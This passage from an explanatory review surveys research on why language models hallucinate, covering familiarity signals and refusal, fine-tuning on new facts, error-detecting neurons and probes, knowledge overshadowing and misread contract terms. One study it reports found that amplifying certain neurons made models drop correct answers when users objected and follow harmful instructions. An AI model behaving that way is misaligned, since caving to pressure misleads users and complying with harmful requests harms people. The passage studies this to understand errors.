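When gathering failed, the subject tended to be obscure and the wrong answer was often nonsensical. In extraction failures, the model often associated the subject more strongly with the wrong answer than with the right one. These errors resemble the failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 to reliably recall facts they had stored.

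The exact split depends on the 1% threshold, which is generous. For Llama-2, it means the right answer was one of 320 candidates, which is weak evidence that the model had the fact ready to use. But Yu and colleagues also ran a causal test. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, kept the cases where the noise happened to make the model favour the right answer, and swapped single vectors between the runs with and without noise. In gathering failures, the vectors that mattered most came mainly from the early feed-forward layers.

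### Familiar names and the default refusal

A model that fails at either step still gives every token a probability, so it can write an answer anyway. To abstain when it should, it needs some internal signal that the fact is missing.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

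One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name feature.

The researchers then changed these features in the chat version of the smaller model while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly every question. When they removed that feature's direction from the network, it declined far fewer than before. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

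Ferrando and colleagues had found both features in the base model, which suggests that post-training connected refusals to a familiarity signal that already existed. The signal also affects recall. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the parts of the network that extract attributes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement for its feed-forward layers out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They used the replacement to graph which features influenced an answer, then tested the graphs by changing the same features in the original model.

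One of their examples uses an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Without the usual chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked the question in a chat, it apologised and declined to name a sport. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that declining is the default, because the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. With Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

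Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport.

The default can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

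In this account, a familiar name can suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the particular fact. This also helps explain invented references, since a model may store paper titles poorly, and a well-known author's name then weakens the signal that would have led it to refuse. The model should be less likely to invent a birthday for Ilse Varnholt, whose name is unfamiliar, than for a minor celebrity.

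The evidence for this circuit is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, although attention does much of the extraction in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied.

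### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and instruction tuning is one form of it. The examples may contain facts that the base model never learned. Some researchers suspected that training a model to repeat those facts would teach it to state things it does not know.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They first asked the base model each question many times, with ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data and tested the model on other questions.

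The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to known ones, and accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is a percentage, $|D|$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind that the model has learned to answer correctly. If half the examples are unknown facts, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it should score about 36.4%.

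Training for longer made the damage worse. After 50 passes through data consisting only of unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% when the researchers stopped training at the best point.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on well-known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the data contained only known facts.

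They then looked for the cause by teaching the model facts about invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the place-like names, but by at most 4 with the codes. The researchers illustrate this with a model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece and then puts Milan there too.

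Their explanation treats each subject's vector as a key for looking up an answer. If training teaches the model answer $a$ for a new subject, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject changes by:

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, the $u$ terms are the output vectors for the answers, $\bar{u}$ is their average under the model's current predictions, and the $k$ terms are the keys. Angle brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. Bergadena's key overlaps heavily with Milan's, so what the model learns about Greece carries over to Milan, while the key for a random code barely overlaps with Milan's. The formula is an idealisation, but it predicted the right order when the team tested four degrees of overlap. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual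 Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of this damage by keeping the model's probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself during training. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

Their experiments count a hallucination only when a model gets wrong what it previously got right. That leaves open whether training on unknown facts also makes a model guess about things it never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary instruction-tuning data and the base version of Qwen 3 4B. They split the training answers into single claims, asked the base model several questions about each one, and counted a claim as known if the model could recall it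 consistently. They then made three training sets with different shares of known claims but the same prompts and the same 302 examples of declining to answer. They trained a model on each set and had it write short biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

| Known claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
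| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model trained only on known claims abstained far more often, although all three models were trained on the same number of refusals. A model seems to learn from its training answers how closely to keep to what it can recall. The most cautious model also wrote the fewest correct claims. The models trained on half known claims and on no known claims barely differed, so the effect does not match the linear one that Gekhman and colleagues found. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on a single small model, and the three training sets also differed in the number of claims per answer.

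### Signals that predict errors

If activations differ between right and wrong answers, a detector could use them to warn of an error. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that signal errors. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured its share of the feed-forward output while the model wrote the words containing the answer. A classifier then picked out the neurons that best separated wrong answers from right ones, which were fewer than one in a thousand in every model. The table shows the range of the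 classifier's accuracy across the six models on new answers, half of them right and half wrong.

| Questions | Selected neurons | Equally many random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| Web searches | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| Biomedicine | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Invented things | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The 43% is from Llama-3.1-8B, whose detector did worse than chance on invented things. In the other five models, the selected neurons did better than the random ones on every set.

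Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, to give up correct answers when the user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so they probably form during pretraining, as the familiarity features do.

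The term "hallucination neurons" is more definite than the evidence supports. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on two models with 4 billion parameters and could again predict errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia in Gemma 3 4B. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in that model closely tracked other neurons that the method had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The selected neurons look like a sample from a larger group that carries much the same information.

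Switching them off did not make the model more accurate either. Its trivia score fell slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Refusals counted as wrong, so part of the drop could come from the model refusing more often.

A practical detector also has to work on subjects it was not trained on. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained neuron detectors on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task a detector was trained on and 0.563, not far above chance, on other kinds. Gao and colleagues' detector did carry over from trivia to biomedicine, but both of those sets consist of short factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code. Mislabeling the sentiment of a news sentence is hardly a hallucination, so part of the drop in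 AUROC may reflect the change of task rather than subject.

Detectors that use whole vectors, known as probes, have the same weakness. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors performed near chance on questions from outside their training data, even when the two sets of questions were similar. Sophisticated detectors had no clear advantage over simple ones.

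*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that, within one set of examples, the activations for wrong answers differ from those for right ones mostly by a shift in a single direction, which a simple probe can detect. On prepared pairs of examples, such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.943. In the model's own text, the shift pointed in an almost unrelated direction, and the AUROC fell to 0.477. The signal also differs between subject areas, though a simple probe can adapt with few new examples. Probes transfer more easily when only the wording around the question changes. In *HACK* (2025), which studied errors about facts the model knows, probes trained with one style of prompt also worked with others.

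Activations may still reveal errors that aren't apparent from a model's answers. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its activations distinguished them from known ones. A feature that responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation" predicted wrong answers in an older Gemma model with an AUROC of 0.732. Kaplan and colleagues cite several studies in which models encoded more knowledge than appeared in their answers.

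*Grounding Probes* (2026) directly compares probing a model's activations with asking the model outright, though for a different kind of error, unfaithfulness to retrieved documents. A second model reads an answer based on the documents, and a probe on the second model's activations estimates whether the documents support the answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.879–0.894, better than asking the second model outright. This result doesn't show that probes beat other methods that use a model's words, such as comparing repeated answers.

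Most of these detectors need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which users of commercial chatbots cannot see. This is one reason researchers have mainly studied small open models, usually with short-answer questions. The results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Having a second model read the answer avoids the access problem, because the second model needs only the text. But each grounding probe works with just one reading model, and its developers tested it only in English and make no claims about medicine, law or finance.

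## How a common pattern overrides a rarer one

A language model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un", the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce overshadowing, in which a common association suppresses the detail in a prompt that calls for a rarer answer. Kim's name follows "North Korea" so often in ordinary text that the model gives much the same answer with or without the word "singer".

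The model may well have learned the name of a North Korean singer, whereas it has no fact to recall when it guesses Ilse Varnholt's birthday. Overshadowing is therefore closer to the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues found in Llama-2.

### Shared text and distinguishing text

Zhang and colleagues compare pairs of statements that consist mostly of shared text and differ only in their distinguishing text. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing text is "singer". Replacing it with "politician" makes "Kim Jong Un" a correct answer.

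One of their training sets contains invented facts about where events took place. In each group, five events have the answer "Dubai" and one has the answer "Istanbul". A model trained on these facts may answer "Dubai" for the Istanbul event too. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer where it is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives that same answer to prompts about the rarer fact. The relative rate is:

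$$R = \frac{\text{HR}}{\text{RR}}$$

If the model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 45%/90%, or 50%. Dividing by RR adjusts for models that have not learned the common answer well and so have less opportunity to misuse it.

Zhang and colleagues expected R to depend on three quantities. The popularity ratio P is the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rarer one, which is 5 in the Dubai example. The model size S is the number of parameters. The length ratio L compares the whole prompt with its distinguishing text:

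$$L = \frac{\text{length of shared text} + \text{length of distinguishing text}}{\text{length of distinguishing text}}$$

The singer prompt has six words of shared text and one of distinguishing text, so L is (6 + 1)/1, or 7. Writing "singer and recording artist" instead would make the distinguishing text four words long and reduce L to (6 + 4)/4, or 2.5.

### The log-linear law

To control these quantities exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied the popularity ratio from 2:1 to 100:1 and the length ratio from 1:1 to 100:1, and used models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. When they changed one quantity and held the other two fixed, R rose in a straight line with its logarithm:

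$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters set how steep each line is, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which R would be zero. The researchers fitted all six constants to their results.

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each tenfold rise in P adds the same amount to R. With invented constants of $\alpha$ = 0.3 and $P_c$ = 0.2, and logarithms to base 10, the law gives:

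| Popularity ratio P | P / P_c | Predicted R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 120% |

The last row shows that the law cannot hold at every ratio, because an R of 120% would mean the model gives the common answer more often where it is wrong than where it is right. The three formulas also do not cover cases where two quantities change together.

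The researchers then used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on sentences about invented facts. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, logic and arithmetic. In one task, many statements such as "8 < 11" competed with a few such as "9.8 > 9.11". The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%. This is a good result for a law fitted to meaningless text, but the researchers chose the popularity ratios themselves. Nobody outside a chatbot's developer can measure the ratio behind a commercial chatbot's answer, and Zhang and colleagues consider measuring it in real text an open problem.

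They also argue theoretically that overshadowing is overgeneralization. They derive an upper limit on a model's error on the common statements. This limit falls as those statements become more numerous and the shared text grows longer, so the conditions that help a model learn the common pattern also lead it to apply the pattern too widely. The derivation explains the direction of the effect, but the logarithmic relationship comes only from the experiments.

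Commercial models could be tested only by changing the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened. When a longer description still said the cat was dead, it gave 50%, which is the answer to the famous version with a live cat. This fits the prediction for length, but it is a single example.

### False answers from true statements

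Removing every false statement from the training data would not prevent overshadowing. An earlier paper from the same group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, sets out how true statements combine into a false one. Let A be the shared text, B and D two distinguishing details, and C and E the answers. The training data contain two true statements:

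$$A + B \rightarrow C \qquad\qquad A + D \rightarrow E$$

If the details have little effect on the model's prediction, it completes A + D with C, because C is the more common continuation of A. The resulting statement is false, even though each part of it comes from a true sentence.

The 2024 experiments show how often this can happen even when the rarer statement is in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on invented facts, including questions about who "is not" a renowned physicist. R was 72.7% when the ordinary version was 10 times as common as the negated one, and 83.0% when it was 100 times as common. For questions about when events happened, R rose from 45.7% to 70.5% over the same range.

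The researchers also looked for the effect in OLMo-7B, a model trained on natural text that is publicly available. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The training data had 431 mentions of the common combination and none of the rarer one, so this error may partly reflect missing facts. A request for male nurses is a better example of overshadowing, because the rarer combination had 5,124 mentions, against 112,177 for the common one. OLMo also named Albert Einstein when asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, although the common version was only about 1.6 times as frequent. These few chosen prompts do not show how often the model makes such errors.

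### Facts a model knows but does not use

A direct test has to establish that the model knows the rarer fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built such a test from 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one out. In one question, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the description ends by stating that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. To check that the model knew who had won, the researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had.

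They tested four models without web search, each with less and with more reasoning before the answer. The last column below is the share of each model's wrong answers where it had answered both of the separate questions correctly.

| Model and reasoning | Wrong answers, names only | Wrong answers, full profiles supplied | Errors despite knowing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
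| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

Each model got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of its errors. The last column probably overstates what the models knew, since random guessing would answer two yes-or-no questions correctly a quarter of the time. Gemini's percentages should also be read with caution, because it helped write the questions and made so few errors that even a few faulty questions would affect them. But luck is unlikely to explain more than half of the errors in most rows, and errors almost disappeared when the researchers put both profiles in the prompt.

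Hu and colleagues explain these errors as competition between two learned patterns, one leading to the right answer and the other a shortcut:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_r} \cdot \frac{q_s}{q_r}$$

Each $\pi$ is how common a pattern was in pretraining, and each $q$ is the probability of the pattern's answer given that pattern. If the shortcut was 20 times as common and the two $q$ values are equal, the shortcut answer is at least about 20 times as probable. The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt favors neither pattern, which nearly amounts to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. It therefore describes the error but doesn't predict when a model will make it.

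Hu and colleagues also did not measure how often the patterns occurred in training. They did check whether the models simply preferred famous names, and found the opposite. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 8.2% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one and on 13.5% of the other questions. They suggest that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, employer or field.

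*Popular but Wrong* (2025) gives more support to popularity as an explanation for wrong answers. In about 40–70% of them, the model named something more popular than the right answer. That is less striking than it sounds, because most alternatives to an obscure right answer are more popular than it is. In only 20–40% of wrong answers, the model named something that appears alongside the question's subject more often than the right answer does. Frequent pairing could therefore explain some of the errors, but not most of them.

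### Whether larger models overshadow more

The law's most surprising part is that R rises with model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so fold rare statements into common patterns. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the comparison mixes model families that differ in more than size. Within a single family, Pythia, R did not rise steadily in the 2024 paper's results. Averaged over four popularity ratios, R was 77.3% for the 160-million-parameter model, between 78.4% and 78.7% for the next three sizes, and 82.1% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the 1-billion-parameter model had the highest R and the 1.4-billion-parameter model had the lowest.

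The answer also depends on when training stops. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens and measured the relative rate after every pass through the data. It often rose to nearly 100% before falling to zero. It rose sooner and fell faster in larger models.

Huang and colleagues trace this overshadowing to the training loss. Early in training, common statements account for most of the loss, so the model mainly learns those and applies their answer everywhere. Once it has learned them, rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. More varied data slowed this recovery. The researchers therefore suspect that some overshadowing persists in large models because their training data are too vast and varied for the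 models to learn every rare statement, but the experiments used small models and did not test this.

A question about a car wash provides evidence from newer and larger models. In February 2026, people on social media shared chatbots' answers when asked whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the person should drive. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek both recommend walking, even though one of them begins by calling the question trickier than it sounds.

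*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how distance and the need for the car affect whether seven open models recommend walking or driving to a car wash. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the probabilities of "walk" and "drive", both for the car wash and for a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car as essential would favor driving to the car wash at every distance, but six models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

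The seventh and largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving throughout. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its recommendation. It did not handle the requirement differently from the other six. Among the six models that failed, the preference for walking did not rise steadily with size. On a broader set of 142 everyday problems with a hidden requirement, GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.6%, the lowest of 14 models.

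Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the requirement, for example by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp that one person can carry. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly every time the requirement applied, but when it did not apply, the model still answered as though it did in 18% of trials, compared with 10% for people. All ten models tested made this error, at rates from 12% to 39%, and made it more often than they missed a requirement that did apply. A model that always answers as though the requirement applies would score well on trick questions, but it would be following another common pattern. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions better than people did, and the difference was slight. Li and colleagues consider the human figure optimistic because they used the same people's judgements to select the questions.

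Other tests change a familiar puzzle instead of hiding a requirement. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse than people on the altered versions, often giving the memorized solution to the original. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles and 50.7% on questions that only looked like riddles. Every model did worse on the lookalikes, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall.

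Making models larger has therefore not removed the problem, but these results do not show that it makes the problem worse. None of the tests on recent models controls how often the competing patterns appeared in training, and the sizes of most of the commercial models are not public. The tests also predate the strongest current models.

### Reused and shortened paths

When an answer requires a chain of facts, a model can follow a familiar chain instead of the one in the prompt. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* by training small models to find routes through networks of points joined by one-way links. The points stand for people or concepts, and the links for relations between them.

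In the first experiment, the full network had 10 points. Each question listed some of the network's links and asked for a route that used only those. When trained on 20% of the available questions, the model first learned which links existed anywhere in the network and used them even when the question left them out. Only later did it learn to keep to the list. Dai and colleagues call this error "path reuse". When the model was trained on 0.1% of the questions, the error persisted however long they trained it.

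They illustrate this with a prompt stating that John is linked to Kim and Kim to Scott. A model that has memorized a direct link from John to Scott gives that link instead of the ones in the prompt. As with the North Korean singer, a learned association overrides the information given.

The second experiment used 1,000 points and listed no links, so the model had to memorize them. Accuracy was nearly perfect early in training but then fell from 100% to 98% in a network with 10 closely linked communities, and from 97% to 85% in one with 50. The model had begun to skip steps, most often jumping to a point three links ahead, and adding layers did not help. Dai and colleagues call this skipping path compression. Points that often appear near each other in the training routes become associated even if no link joins them, and the model eventually treats the association as a link. It tended to skip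 points with few links, especially those that connect two communities, and jump to points with many.

Path compression could produce flattening, because a skipped step may contain a condition. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure prevents strokes in people whose pressure was high. A model that skips the middle step may generate the claim that the drug prevents strokes, with no mention of who benefits. Dai and colleagues trained models on short stories built from routes among 500 fictional people. The models followed the routes most completely early in training and skipped more people later, even though the loss stayed low. The study did not test claims like the one about the drug.

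More training reduced path reuse when there were enough examples, just as it reduced overshadowing in Huang and colleagues' models, but it increased path compression. Both groups trained small models with repeated passes through artificial data, so the timing of these changes may be quite different in a large model that sees most of its text only a few times.

Further training repaired some of the compressed paths. Reinforcement learning that rewarded routes whose links all existed raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Training on correct examples raised it by up to about 20, but sometimes made heavily compressed models worse. A program can easily check whether links exist in an artificial network, but there is no complete list of valid links for human knowledge.

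### Contrastive decoding

Overshadowing leaves a trace that a program can use. If deleting a word from the prompt barely changes the model's predictions, the word had little influence on them. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoDA, deletes one word at a time to find the overshadowed one, then favors the tokens that this word makes more probable. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens by comparing two sets of predictions. For a token $y$ that is reasonably probable both with the full prompt $X$ and with the shortened prompt $X'$, the score is:

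$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

Suppose the word "singer" lowers the probability of "Kim" from 0.50 to 0.40 and raises the probability of the first token of a real singer's name from 0.01 to 0.05. "Kim" becomes 0.8 times as probable and the singer's token 5 times as probable, so CoDA chooses the singer's token. To exclude absurd tokens, CoDA considers only those with at least 1% of the probability of the most likely token.

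Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with always choosing the most probable token, using MemoTrap, NQ-Swap and their own overshadowing test. MemoTrap tests whether a model can follow instructions to give well-known sayings unusual endings, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts". NQ-Swap changes a name in a supplied document and tests whether the model uses the new name. The table shows the largest gain on each test.

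| Test | Model | Most probable token | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama-2-7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | Llama-2-7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Overshadowing, random tokens | Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |

Even with these gains, the models were wrong more than half the time. The effect on general tests was small and mixed. Llama-2-7B lost 1.5 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and gained 2.2 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. CoDA must rerun the model for each word it deletes, and it needs token probabilities that a chat window does not show.

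Users of commercial chatbots can more easily change the prompt or ask for more reasoning, but neither works reliably. More reasoning cut Claude's errors on the scientist questions by about three quarters but slightly raised Gemini's. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model better at telling when the hidden requirement applied. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where the requirement always applied, but on the paired questions the model was no better at noticing when the requirement did not apply.

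## How specialist terms and different legal rules get merged

A distribution agreement requires the distributor to notify the manufacturer of any unauthorized use of the "Trademarks", which the contract defines as only the names in Exhibit A. If another company starts using a confusingly similar name that is not in Exhibit A, the duty does not apply, even though in everyday usage this looks like a trademark problem that the distributor should report. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, whether the distributor had to report the similar name. The model answered wrongly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly when it also saw the definition.

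A local meaning is the meaning or scope that one document or community gives to a term. Missing a local meaning resembles overshadowing, because a common meaning displaces a rarer one. But the prompt about the North Korean singer contained the word "singer", whereas nothing in the reporting clause shows that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning, because whoever drafted it assumed that readers would know the definitions. An answer can therefore be consistent with every passage the model has seen and still be wrong under the contract as a whole.

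### Redefined, invented and ordinary words

To measure the effect, Wu and Xiao made up a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. It included common words with new meanings, invented words, and common words with their usual meanings. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages that used the terms, without seeing the definitions. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got wrong.

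| Type of term | Questions | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 156 | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented words | 158 | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common words with their usual meaning | 142 | 4.2% | 14.8% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The passages evidently contained useful clues, even about invented words, which could not have been in any model's training data. A likely explanation for the order of the rows is that an invented word has no usual meaning to conflict with the clues. Rarity cannot explain the order, since the invented words are the rarest of all.

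A term's rarity does matter when the surrounding passage doesn't make its meaning clear. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examines LLM translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The models handled fairly common technical terms such as *krasis* ("mixture") but failed on rare ones, including many that experts find easy because they have a clear English equivalent.

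The two GPT models rarely fail to apply a definition given in the prompt, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does not do so reliably. Wu and Xiao tested the models on 1,244 human-written questions, each of which gives a word a new meaning in the prompt. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%.

Different models also tend to make the same errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly answered 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems, although faulty questions would also produce some of this overlap.

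### Wrong answers that repeat

When a model guesses a birthday, its answer tends to change from one attempt to the next, but its errors about local meanings often stay the same. Wu and Xiao tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions, made up of the 456 above and 305 more about redefined words. For each question, they recorded the model's first answer with random sampling turned off, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1.

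| Type of term | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Majority of samples wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 168 of 461 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Invented words | 40 of 158 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Common words with their usual meaning | 21 of 142 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |
| All | 229 of 761 | 93 (41%) | 142 (62%) |

The percentages are shares of the wrong first answers. Taking the majority answer would correct only 38% of these errors overall. On 61 of the 229 questions, all ten samples were right even though the first answer was wrong. This is odd because a first answer generated without random sampling should normally be typical, so a single run appears to be a noisy measure of what this model tends to answer.

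For redefined words, disagreement among the ten samples barely separated wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.557, where 0.5 is chance. The model's stated confidence scored 0.463. For invented words, disagreement scored 0.641 and stated confidence 0.715. A familiar word may therefore make a model treat a question as answerable, much as a familiar name does. These results come from one model and, for redefined words, from only 69 errors.

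Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed to report its own confidence, was better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones when contract questions came with an explanation of the term, drafted from the contract. The AUROC of its confidence score rose from 0.636 without the explanation to 0.868 with it. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better calibration may account for only part of the rise.

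### What a definition can repair

Wu and Xiao tested whether a model could fill the gap by defining the term before it answers. They used the same 761 questions and gave DeepSeek V4 Flash different texts to read.

| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
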